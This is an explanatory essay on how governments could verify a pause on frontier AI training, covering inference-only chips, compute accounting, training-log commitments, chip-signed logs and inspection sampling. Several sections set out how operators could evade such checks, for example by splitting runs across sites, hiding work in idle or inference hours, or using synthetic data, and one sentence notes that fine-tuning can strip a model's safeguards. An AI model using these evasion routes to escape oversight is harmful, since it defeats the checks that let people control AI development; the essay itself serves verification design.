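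The safe number of chips also falls as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. One H100 could do that in seven weeks at full speed. A pause would probably slow this progress, particularly if governments also restricted research on training methods, as *The Closing Window* proposes. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. The ceiling also covers only chips that the verifier has found.

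### Chips that must stay off

If an agreement requires the chips at a site to be off, a verifier can show compliance without seeing any code or data by confirming that the chips are all there and all off, because a chip can't compute without power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists shutting chips off and monitoring workloads as two ways to control how people use them, and shutting them off needs much less new technology.

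Timed signals don't help here, because a chip that is off can't answer. A landmark would get no reply from a chip in sealed storage, a chip on its way to a smuggler or a chip the operator had disconnected from the internet to train in secret, so it couldn't tell them apart. The verifier needs people or cameras on site. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. To confirm a shutdown, the verifier would also have to seal or meter the power supply.

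Operators could reverse a shutdown quickly, and the 10,000-chip site could pass 10^24 FLOP between two inspections. The seals would therefore have to send an alarm, or workers would have to dismantle the machines so that restarting them took weeks.

The problem gets worse if countries keep making chips during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute can grow even while everyone complies, so a country that later cheats can catch up with the paused frontier sooner. With ten times as many idle chips, it could complete the same forbidden run in roughly a tenth of the time.

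Shutting down the 10,000-chip site would also idle about $310 million of hardware and cut customers off from every service that ran there, including services that a training ban isn't meant to affect.

### Chips that cannot practically train

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" on training new frontier models, for perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train them and make inference-only chips instead. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available. Fithian and Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher, are co-authors. The plan assumes that the United States and China both take part.

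Holliday says that an inference-only chip would restrict operations needed only for training, and that manufacturers could also make it run only approved models. Three of the paper's authors, writing in the Indian business newspaper Mint, suggest building an approved model's weights into the chip.

Taalas, a Toronto startup, has already built a chip of this kind, the HC1, with the weights of Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B built into its transistors. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes how this avoids fetching weights from separate memory, a step that uses most of the energy in ordinary AI chips. Taalas claims that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had published independent tests when AI Central wrote about it.

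The HC1's owner can't change the weights in the silicon, but the chip also has ordinary memory that can hold adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Someone could train an adapter on another machine and load it. A government that wanted to allow only approved models would therefore have to decide whether an approved model with an unapproved adapter still counts as approved.

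Chips like these have been hard to sell because developers replace their best models often. Mint predicts that a pause would make the chips more attractive, since an approved model would stay near the frontier for years.

There are also less drastic ways to separate inference from training. Article VII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty, which covers chip use, mentions limits on a chip's speed or on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read and write data. Scher and Thiergart would limit the connections between groups of existing chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry a chatbot's answers but is too slow to combine many groups in one training run.

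How well slow connections work again depends on the limit. One isolated group of 128 H100s, running at 35% of peak, would need about seven years to reach the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP but only eight and a half months to reach the treaty proposal's limit of 10^24. Slow connections would therefore enforce the EU's figure quite well if it were a ban, while the treaty proposal's limit would also require smaller groups or some check on the work inside each group.

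With a true inference-only chip, the verifier mainly needs to know what kind of chip it is, and its location matters much less. Holliday says nobody could efficiently train a new frontier model even with a large number of them. The verifier can then concentrate on the factories and the older chips.

Chip factories are relatively easy to watch. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. According to an article in Mint, each machine ships in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. It considers a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today, but warns that one becomes feasible as the training limit falls, because fewer or weaker chips are then enough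 to break the limit.

A hardwired pause also deals with part of the problem that *Agreements Have a Clock* describes. The world's computing power could keep growing, but most of the growth would be in chips that can't be used to catch up.

MIRI notes that some companies, such as Groq, already sell chips specialised for inference, and that these are probably inefficient for the main phase of training, though a determined state might use them anyway. Designers would have to deliberately make inference-only chips resist training. The weak point is the existing training-capable chips, which would keep running until enough replacements were available. An article in Mint concedes that a pause might not last without a sufficiently complete census of these chips. Fithian expects to find the vast majority through sales records and tax filings, because a business that buys $10 million of computers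 has a strong incentive to claim the deduction.

The verifier would also have to check that these older chips were not training while they waited for replacement. Fithian says that researchers have done a lot of work on tools for this, but that the tools will probably need some time to become really solid. The authors also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could keep using training-capable chips for declared work. The preserves would need checks on chip use for as long as they existed. So the hardwired pause reduces how much workload verification governments need, but depends on it at the start.

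### Would a pause today mean a shutdown?

David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the tools for verifying workloads are not ready, so a treaty to pause training signed now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. Once the tools were ready, the data centres could turn back on. He says he is not an expert and used AI agents heavily for the research.

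Other work supports him on the state of the tools. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, confidence that checks on inference would substantially slow training requires at least one of three things: proof that accounts for more than 95% of a chip's computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or re-computation of outputs strict enough to cut the capacity for smuggling out hidden data below 0.01%. The essay's author knew of no prototype that had reached any of these levels.

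Even 95% would leave a lot of compute at a large site. At Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, the other 5% would equal about 35,000 H100s, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than a day at 35% of peak performance.

In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez says that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow while people carried on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do now. That is true, since developers can stop training without switching off their chatbots. But a rival government would still need a way to confirm that they had stopped.

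Not knowing what registered chips compute is less of a problem within one country. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, proposes that the US government could begin with a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power for inference for outside customers. It considers this rule a stopgap that would be relatively simple to enforce. A government can question employees, demand records and prosecute its own companies, and MIRI notes that domestic companies tend to be less willing than foreign states to break the rules.

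Rival governments could also avoid a shutdown if they gave each other enough access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies, where they could read internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use, relying on the companies' existing monitoring systems. The proposal's supporters think this could reliably verify even fairly detailed restrictions, but the two governments would have to expose some of their most valuable commercial and military secrets to each other. Scher and Thiergart argue, similarly but more cautiously, that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

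David's claim therefore holds for a strict treaty between rivals who refuse to let each other's inspectors see what the chips are doing. It is too pessimistic for a domestic pause, and it underestimates what inspectors could do if governments let them in. He is more convincing when he says that workload verification is what would let data centres run, since inspectors who read work logs and code are also verifying workloads, without special hardware.

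The kind of verification also determines which AI work could resume. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checking that chips run only permitted models from checking that training stays within agreed limits. Checking training is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue during a pause. Lui warns against putting most of the available money and political effort into inference-only verification.

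Allowing all inference is safe only while no existing model is too dangerous to run. *The Closing Window* would permit inference on today's models, but if developers created catastrophically dangerous ones, it would also require monitoring of inference, including on small clusters that could run them.

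## What there is to know about a chip's work

Finding a data centre is much easier than learning how its operator uses it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the step between the two a large leap. How large it is depends on the rule. An inspector enforcing a shutdown only needs to know whether the chips are on, while one enforcing a ban on certain training data needs to know a lot about the data. A verifier at the 10,000-chip site might face any of six questions, which get harder in roughly this order:

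| Question | A rule that depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| Is the chip busy? | Chips must stay off during a pause |
| Is the work AI? | AI work must stop, but weather forecasting may continue |
| Is it training or inference? | Chatbots may keep running, but nobody may train |
| How many FLOP went into it? | No training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP |
| Which model, data and code did it use? | Operators may run only approved models |
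| Does the result satisfy the rule? | Nobody may deploy a model widely until it passes safety tests |

The order is only rough, because a partial answer to a hard question can be easier to get than a full answer to a simple one. For example, the most FLOP a site could have performed depends only on its chips and how long they were on, whether they were training a model or simulating weather.

Finding the FLOP of one particular run takes more work. The same chip-hours could have gone into one large training run, a hundred small ones or running a chatbot. Knowing which chips had fast links to one another helps, since a large run needs them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, treat checking those links as a separate task from checking the chips' location and from checking what they train or run.

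### Classification, accounting and detailed verification

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that the companies that rent out computing power should help governments enforce AI rules. Besides checking who their customers are, these companies could do three things:

- Workload classification sorts a job into a type, such as training, inference or something other than AI. Graphics and scientific computing sometimes use AI chips too.
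- Compute accounting estimates how much computation a customer used.
- Detailed workload verification checks particulars of the code or data, such as which model ran, which dataset a developer trained it on, or whether anyone carried out a required safety test.

Baker and colleagues have since used the term "compute accounting" more strictly, to mean checking that declared activities account for all the large-scale computing that took place. A training ban requires this stricter check, because a correct estimate of a site's total FLOP doesn't help if the operator can leave a third of it unexplained.

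Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that cloud companies could probably classify and account for large training runs and large inference jobs, mostly with data they already collect. They thought detailed verification was impossible unless the company looked directly at its customer's code or data. Confidential computing, a feature of some chips, might change that. It runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result, so a verifier can learn whether a model passed a test without seeing the model.

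In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board was more optimistic. It listed the origin of training data and compliance with safety evaluations among what verifiers could check today or in the near future, alongside the amount of compute and its split between training and inference. Heim and colleagues' caution seems more justified at sites where inspectors can't read the files.

Even the more favourable judgments by Heim and colleagues depend on who is cheating. In their main scenario, a customer might lie, but a separate company holds the billing records and network data that would expose the lie. In a treaty between rivals, the operator holding those records might be the one lying. Heim and colleagues also expect work to be harder to classify when customers disguise it. They compare this to criminals splitting a bank transfer to stay under a reporting threshold. A developer could train part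 of a model with one cloud company and then continue with another. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want companies to report how fast a customer can compute as well as how much computing it does in total.

### The four claims a verifier has to check

Baker and colleagues start from what the operator declares. Their working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, breaks the verifier's job into four subgoals. Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip site declares that it spent 70% of its chip-hours on a chatbot and 30% on training a small model. The verifier would then have to establish that:

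- Declared uses are accurate: the site really ran this chatbot and trained this model.
- Declared uses comply: the small model's training stayed within the limit and had any approval it needed.
- Known sites have no undeclared uses: the chatbot and the small model account for everything the 10,000 chips did.
- No site is undeclared: the operator has no other large cluster somewhere else.

If all four claims are true, the operator has not used large amounts of compute in a forbidden way. Location checks help mainly with the last claim, because they can reveal that registered chips have moved to a hidden site.

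An operator can declare its work honestly and still break the rule, so accuracy and compliance need separate checks. Baker and colleagues give the example of a company that openly reports a deployment and hopes nobody notices that the deployment lacked a required approval. Reading the declaration carefully may be enough to catch a violation that was honestly declared, while catching a false declaration takes technical work, such as re-running a sample of the work.

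FlashProve, a recent prototype built by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and several partners, shows how much the four claims differ. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The operator first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and is needed only once per model. After that, anyone can check the proof for a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds.

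Producing a proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, so an operator would probably prove only a random sample of replies. The team also does not promise that its paper, its formally checked protocol and its running code all match. Even a flawless version would address only the first claim, because the operator could produce a valid proof for every chatbot reply the verifier picked while a third of the site's chips trained a forbidden model.

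This is why a ban is harder to verify than a promise to do something. A company that wants to show customers which model they are talking to needs to establish only the first claim, and Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can skip some subgoals for such narrow purposes. A verifier needs all four claims to show that nobody trained a forbidden model.

The four claims can also be used to test any proposed scheme. A rational cheat would choose the violation least likely to be caught, so if a scheme would catch 90% of violations of each of three claims but only 20% of hidden sites, the chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20%. The chance can be even lower if the operator splits the violation. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, an operator could do 6 × 10^23 at a declared site and 6 × 10^23 at a hidden one, exceeding the limit in total but not at either site. Baker and colleagues suggest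 a buffer, for example halving the threshold for each check.

Baker and colleagues' framework covers only "large-scale" computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for multiple months. The smallest such case might be 2,000 H100s running for two months. At 35% of peak, that is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. An operator could therefore break that treaty without doing anything Baker and colleagues' methods aim to catch. They suggest that a practical threshold might be higher still, perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips. Their methods suit an agreement about the most advanced models much better than they suit a strict ban.

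Scale also limits which data rules a verifier can enforce. Baker and colleagues say a verifier could enforce a rule covering 90% of a model's training data but might not be able to enforce one covering all of it, because an operator could train on the last fraction with very little compute. A ban on any training with certain biological data would have to cover all of the training data.

Finally, a model can satisfy the rule and still be dangerous. A rule might allow any model trained with fewer than a certain number of FLOP, or any that scores below a certain mark on a test of bioweapons knowledge. Checking chips can't establish whether those models are safe.

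### Work that is hard to call training or inference

Several common ways of improving a model don't fit neatly on either side of the line between training and inference.

Reinforcement learning improves a model by having it attempt many tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and only the adjustment changes the weights. By the rule of thumb from the formula for training compute, generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so if the model trains on every token it generates, inference accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. Inference can take a much larger share of chip time, because chips generate text one token at a time and spend much of that time waiting for memory. If they run at 5% of peak speed during generation and 35% during training, inference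 takes about 70% of the chip time.

An operator can also do the two parts in different places. Chips at a declared site generate the attempts, and a much smaller hidden cluster adjusts the weights. The declared site then does only inference, even though most of the project's work happens there. A verifier that checked only whether the chips were doing inference would find nothing wrong. It might notice if it also checked which model was running, since the operator would have to keep loading new weights that were not on any approved list.

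Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little more, usually on a small, specialised dataset. It changes the model's weights but can take very little compute. Fine-tuning a model like Llama 4 Maverick on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 17 billion × 1 billion, or 10^20 FLOP. That is a ten-thousandth of the treaty proposal's limit, and the 10,000-chip site could do it in about half a minute. Yet fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A FLOP limit is poorly suited to preventing this, so it makes more sense to require that any model an operator runs exactly match an approved one.

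Heim and colleagues put fine-tuning in a separate stage, which they call enhancement, between training and deployment. Their favourable judgment of workload classification covered large training and deployment jobs, but not enhancement.

Developers can also train a new model on text that a stronger model has written. Suppose the stronger model has ten times as many weights. Writing each token then takes about 20 operations for every weight in the new model, while training on it takes six. A developer could report a legal run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP and leave out the 3 × 10^24 FLOP of inference used to write the data.

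A recital in the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the law, counts both fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data towards a model's training compute. This definition is sensible, but harder to check than a count of the compute used in the final training run. If the synthetic text comes from another company's chatbot, the developer may not know how much compute went into generating it, and the other company may see only a customer who sends many queries.

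Researchers often discard the results of training runs when they compare designs or test new hardware. While it is under way, such a run looks like any other, but it leaves no new model to evaluate. It should still count in full under a FLOP limit, because the researchers keep what they learned and nobody can easily confirm that the weights were deleted. A model with 400 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a single drive. Baker and colleagues mention limits on compute-intensive algorithm experiments as a costly way to slow AI progress, and under such a limit a verifier would be looking for discarded runs like these.

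If a rule defines training as computation that changes weights, an operator could also evade it by having its chips calculate the changes and save them for another computer to apply later. The rule would have to cover the backward pass to prevent this. But researchers also use backward passes to study how finished models work, so the rule would need an exception or would stop some harmless research.

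In all these cases, a verifier who watched the chips for an hour could not tell whether the operator was breaking the rule. The verifier would also need to know which weights went in, what came out, and what the operator did with the output. A rule that counts all the compute that contributes to a new model fits these cases best but requires the most evidence.

### Inference-only or limited training

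People who want a verified pause disagree about whether to start by making sure that chips do only inference or by building tools that can also check that training stays within agreed limits.

The AI Futures Project favours starting with inference in AI 2040, its plan for how governments could handle advanced AI. Plan A is the deal it wants the United States and China to make. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, chip companies would sell only to licensed customers, auditors from both countries would check compliance, and the two governments could track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Further work listed for Plan A includes building the capacity to refit data centres to do only inference.

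The best argument for this approach is that inference is repetitive. If operators may run only a short list of approved models, the verifier can sample outputs and check whether one of those models produced them. Each new training run is different, so the verifier has to understand unfamiliar code and decide whether it complies. Checking training also exposes more trade secrets. Baker and colleagues describe a developer's weights and algorithms as its core intellectual property, and the verifier may need evidence about both. Checking inference raises a privacy problem because the inputs include what users typed, but a company might accept that more readily than showing a rival how it trains its models.

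Inference checks might also be ready sooner than training checks. In a LessWrong discussion of one such verification system, a commenter who appears to be its designer calls inference verification and training verification "different beasts" and suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until training verification is ready.

These checks can be useful even if developers eventually get around them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that get around the strictest inference-only measures, if they could do it at all. That assumes AI doesn't greatly speed up the research, which is a less safe assumption now than it was a few years ago. The delay would give governments more time to develop better measures.

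Lui is right to warn against putting most of the money and political effort into inference checks. Both the treaty proposal and the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would allow some approved training. A verifier who could only confirm that chips were doing inference would have to forbid those runs too or take the operator's word for them. Governments would also find it hard to end the pause gradually, because they could not permit one training run and check that it was the only one.

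This affects what governments can agree to. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can tell if the others are complying. If the only rule they can check is a ban on all training, a milder agreement that more countries would sign may never be an option.

The hard cases also weaken the inference-only approach. A site that does only inference can still contribute most of the compute for a new model if developers use it to generate training data or attempts at tasks. Advocates of inference-only checks can answer that the verifier should also control which models run and how much data leaves the site. That would help, but the verifier would then have to collect much of the evidence that the simpler rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

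Checks on training and checks on inference may need much of the same equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that records network traffic and evaluates it in a separate step. The same recordings could help show whether chips were training, whether they ran only approved models, or whether anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose. If that works, governments could install the recorders for inference checks and add training checks later without rebuilding their data centres. Cutting the fast links between groups of chips would be less flexible, because someone would have to reconnect them before any large approved run could start.

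If a pause has to begin within a year, checking inference first is probably the better choice, because an imperfect check would be ready in time and a good one would not. But it would be a mistake to wait until the pause has begun to research how to check training if the agreement is supposed to last.

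## Training logs and compute accounting

Developers already keep records of their training runs so they can restart a crashed run from a saved copy and work out why one model learned better than another. A verifier would naturally start with these records, but the developers who wrote them also have the most to hide.

### What a log holds

A training log is a running list of facts about one training run. Together with the files it refers to, such as datasets and saved weights, it makes up the training record. Suppose the 10,000-chip site uses a tenth of its chips to train a model with 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. A useful log would contain:

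- Start and end: the beginning of 1 March to the end of 20 March
- Chips used: the serial numbers of 1,000 chips, as they appear in the chip register
- Chip-hours: 480,000 (1,000 chips × 24 hours × 20 days)
- Data and code: the exact versions of the dataset and the training program, and the program's settings
- Saved weights: a copy of the model from each day of the run
- Loss curve: the model's prediction error over time, which usually falls quickly at first and then slowly

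In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) uses "training transcript" to mean a training run's data, its settings and the weights saved during training. The settings include the random seed, a number that determines the training program's random choices and is needed to repeat part of the run.

The entries in a training log have to agree with one another. At 35% of peak speed, 480,000 chip-hours come to about 6.05 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × training tokens gives 6 × 10 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10^23. If the operator had logged only 2 trillion tokens, the chips would have been running at about 7% of peak, and the verifier would want to know why. This check catches careless mistakes and careless lies, but not entries that an operator has falsified consistently.

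Storage is a minor obstacle. At two bytes per weight, each saved copy of this model takes up 20 gigabytes, so the 20 daily copies would fit on a memory card. For inference logs, Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping users' prompts would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of processing them. Keeping prompts does raise privacy concerns, because they can contain medical details or state secrets, and some AI companies offer customers the option of having nothing stored. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting prompts after a few days, letting large customers store their own, or keeping only a random sample that the verifier picks without seeing the contents.

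### Fixing a log in time

A verifier who first asks for the log in December has given the operator nine months to edit it. Commitments prevent this without requiring the operator to hand over its files:

1. The operator finishes one piece of the record, such as the weights saved on 5 March.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a different one.
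3. It sends the string to the verifier, who writes down the date. This string is the commitment, and it is far too short to reveal the weights.
4. In December the verifier asks for the file, or has a computer that both sides trust examine it, and calculates the string again. If it matches the one from March, the file is unchanged.

With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives the same string. The operator can also put each day's string into the next day's file, which fixes the order of the entries. The operator should add random characters to short entries before hashing them. Otherwise, if an entry contained only the number of chips, the verifier could try every number from 1 to 10,000 until one matched.

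A commitment shows that a file existed by the date of the commitment, but the file could have been created much earlier. An operator could commit in March to weights that it trained the previous autumn. To rule this out, the verifier can send a random number on 1 March and require the operator to use it as the run's random seed. The verifier should also accept only one log per run, since an operator that committed to two conflicting logs could later produce whichever suited it.

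Committing to a hash of the training log forces the operator to settle on its account before it knows which parts the verifier will check, but it doesn't show that the log is accurate. If a run used 1,500 chips and the operator recorded 1,000, the false log will still match its hash when the verifier checks it later. The operator's account then has to be consistent with billing records, power use, and the results if someone re-runs a sample of the training.

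Commitments also don't help if the operator keeps no log of the forbidden run. To detect that a log is missing, the verifier has to account for all of the site's chip-hours.

### Where the chip-hours went

Compute accounting rests on an identity:

available chip-hours = declared training + declared inference + idle time + unexplained remainder

The two sides of a compute account always balance, because the remainder is defined as whatever is left. The balance is informative only if the remainder is small and the other entries are well supported. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which each data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did. After the verifier checks the entries, the data centre must show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. They say this last step is not trivial.

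The 10,000-chip site has 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its accounts might look like this:

| Entry | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training (the example run) | 480,000 | 6.7% |
| Declared inference | 5,760,000 | 80% |
| Idle time | 600,000 | 8.3% |
| Unexplained remainder | 360,000 | 5% |
| Available | 7,200,000 | 100% |

One chip-hour at 35% of peak is about 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP, so the 5% remainder comes to about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than half of the treaty proposal's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but an operator can save a model's weights at the end of one month and continue training it the next. The same 5% would pass the limit after about 66 days and reach 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year.

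The problem also grows with the number of sites. If 500 chips, or 5 per cent, are unaccounted for at a 10,000-chip site, an operator with twenty such sites would have 10,000 chips unaccounted for, which could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Slow links between sites would make it difficult to combine these chips in a single training run, but the operator could instead train a separate forbidden model at each site.

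To find out how small the remainder must be, the verifier divides the limit by the total that the chips could perform over the period:

| Limit on one run | Largest safe remainder, one site for a year | Largest safe remainder, twenty sites for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (treaty proposal's ban) | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU presumption) | 9% | 0.5% |
| 10^26 FLOP (threshold in New York's new law) | 91% | 4.5% |

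An unexplained remainder of 5% would be small enough to rule out a hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP at one site, but not one of 10^24. These figures assume that hidden training also runs at 35% of peak. If the operator reached 50%, the largest safe remainder for the strictest limit at one site would fall from 0.9% to about 0.6%. It would also fall as the agreement gets older, from 0.9% to 0.3% over three years, unless the verifier decides that hours left unexplained in the first year no longer matter.

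### Errors in the other entries

A small remainder proves little if the operator can hide work in the other entries, and idle time is the easiest place to hide it. If the verifier has only the operator's word that chips stood idle for 600,000 hours, those hours should be added to the remainder. The site then has 960,000 unverified chip-hours in one month, equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the treaty proposal's limit.

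Inference is the largest entry, so a modest exaggeration there hides a lot of compute. If the chatbot needed 5.2 million chip-hours and the operator declared 5.76 million, the difference would be about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the visible remainder.

The verifier therefore has to estimate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues give one way to do it:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

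The difficulty is utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware, the type of work and how well the engineers wrote the software. At 35% utilisation, the example run of 6.05 × 10^23 FLOP explains all 480,000 declared chip-hours. If the operator secretly reached 50%, the run needed only 336,000, leaving 144,000 for something else.

A cautious verifier would assume 50% utilisation from the start, so that better engineering could not create hidden capacity. But an honest operator that achieved only 35% would then be unable to account for 144,000 chip-hours, or 2% of the site's total that month. To address such false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could use the best utilisation that similar clusters have achieved in practice, and could help a slow operator reach that level, perhaps with compensation. They note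 that around 50% is already common in training. Helping the operator has an obvious drawback for a state that wants to keep its rival behind, because it means teaching the rival to train models more efficiently.

Training programs often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result. A counter on the chip includes these repeats, but the formula based on weights and tokens does not. The two totals can therefore differ even when everyone is honest, so an agreement has to specify which one it limits.

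Some chips may not be logged at all. When Shavit wrote, he knew of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. He proposed exempting some chips from logging until someone found one, and pushing operators to reduce the number over time. Exempt chips count as part of the remainder. Exempting 500 at the example site would put 5% of the site's chips in the remainder before the verifier had checked anything else.

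### Who keeps the log

So far the operator has supplied most of the entries. The developer, the company renting out the chips, and the chips themselves can each produce a different kind of log:

| Source of the log | What it can cover | Why it might be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The whole run, including data, code, saved weights and loss curve | The developer can lie or leave out entire runs |
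| Cloud provider | Which customer had which chips and for how long, often with power use and network traffic | The provider doesn't see the code or data, and may have to guess the utilisation |
| Chip | Signed fingerprints of the weights in its memory at random moments | Someone with physical access may extract the key or disable the logging |

Of the three, only the developer's log could contain the answers to every question a verifier might ask, but it is also the easiest to falsify. Even an honestly kept log may understate the compute behind a model if the developer left out failed experiments or synthetic data generation.

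Cloud providers have less reason to lie, and their customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing data, according to Heim and colleagues. But a provider's log would not include the dataset, the saved weights or the loss curve.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an audit of cloud providers could work. For each customer, the provider collects billing records and allocation logs, which show who had which chips and when. It estimates the customer's FLOP with the hardware formula, checks the total against the hours it billed, and reports to BIS or to an accredited auditor twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce such audits in about a year, and rate their effectiveness as medium.

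If the provider can't measure utilisation, it can assume a standard figure. In the example, assuming 35%, the provider would record 6 × 10^23 FLOP for a customer who rented 1,000 chips for 20 days. If the customer actually reached 50%, the true total would be about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Such errors matter only for some rules. The November 2026 export rule limits how much processing power a Chinese firm can rent at one time, so a data centre operator only needs to know which chips the customer had. A limit on training applies to the total FLOP performed, which also depends on how heavily the chips were used.

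To catch customers who divide a training run between providers, Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. This might catch a customer that uses its own name, but catching one that uses shell companies would also depend on the providers' identity checks.

The provider's log is not independent when the developer owns the data centre, as Google and Meta do. Heim and colleagues want their rules to treat a company's use of its own chips like use by an outside customer. This would produce a second set of records, but the same company would keep both.

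### Logs that the chip signs

A log that the chip itself produces would depend much less on anyone's honesty. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software briefly pauses the chip's work at random moments, copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to the operator's storage, and calculates the hash of that copy. The chip then either stores the hash where only the built-in software can write, or signs it with its secret key and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip can't resume work until the server replies.

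The chip has to hash the weights in its memory at random moments, because an operator that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand. The operator must later explain every hash by producing a training record that leads to those weights. It could still write a false record, but it would have to invent a training run that would have produced exactly the same weights. Shavit thinks this would plausibly be very difficult, but he leaves the proof as an open problem.

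One chip holds only a fragment of a large model's weights, so the hash alone is not enough to determine the size of the run or the data. The hash is useful for checking the developer's log.

Baker and colleagues describe a related scheme in which the operator declares, when it loads a job, whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. Software on the chip checks the declaration and issues a signed certificate. To stop the operator from discarding certificates, the chip could count the ones it issues. It could also include the chip-hours used in each certificate, so that a missing one would leave a gap in the site's accounts. The scheme also needs a way to detect whether the operator is running the chip above its rated speed to gain unrecorded compute.

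These designs all need chips that resist tampering, and an operator with a chip in its own building has unlimited time to attack it. Shavit accepts that a well-resourced state could probably defeat the protections. He argues that most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could see, so the verifier should physically examine a random sample of chips.

The sample can be fairly small. Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip site continues a run for another 10^24 FLOP after it has passed the limit of 10^24, and does this extra work within 30 days. Even at full speed, it needs at least 386 chips, or 3.9% of the site. Shavit's example has each chip save a hash about once every ten days, so about 95% of those chips will have saved at least one during the month. A chip picked at random then has a 3.7% chance of holding evidence. Checking 62 chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding at least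 one:

1 − (1 − 0.037)^62 ≈ 0.90

At that rate, inspectors would check about 750 chips a year at this one site. That figure rises in proportion to the number of chips and falls as the forbidden run gets larger, so sampling works much better for frontier-scale runs than for runs just over a strict limit.

The calculation assumes that every chip at the site can produce these logs. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that some might be impossible to upgrade. O'Gara and colleagues reviewed proposals for building such checks into hardware and listed protection against physical attack by states as an open problem. A verifier starting now would mostly rely on logs from developers and cloud providers.

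### What the law requires

Existing laws require developers to record much less than a verifier would need. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the computing resources used for training, the training time, and information about the training data and its sources. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

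The documentation therefore includes the total compute and duration from the example log and a general description of the data. Annex XI does not require chip serial numbers, daily copies of the weights or commitments. It also applies model by model, so nobody has to explain what else a data centre was used for. The Commission accepts a 30% error in the compute figure, while under the treaty proposal's ban, compute accounting at one site would have to be accurate to within 1%.

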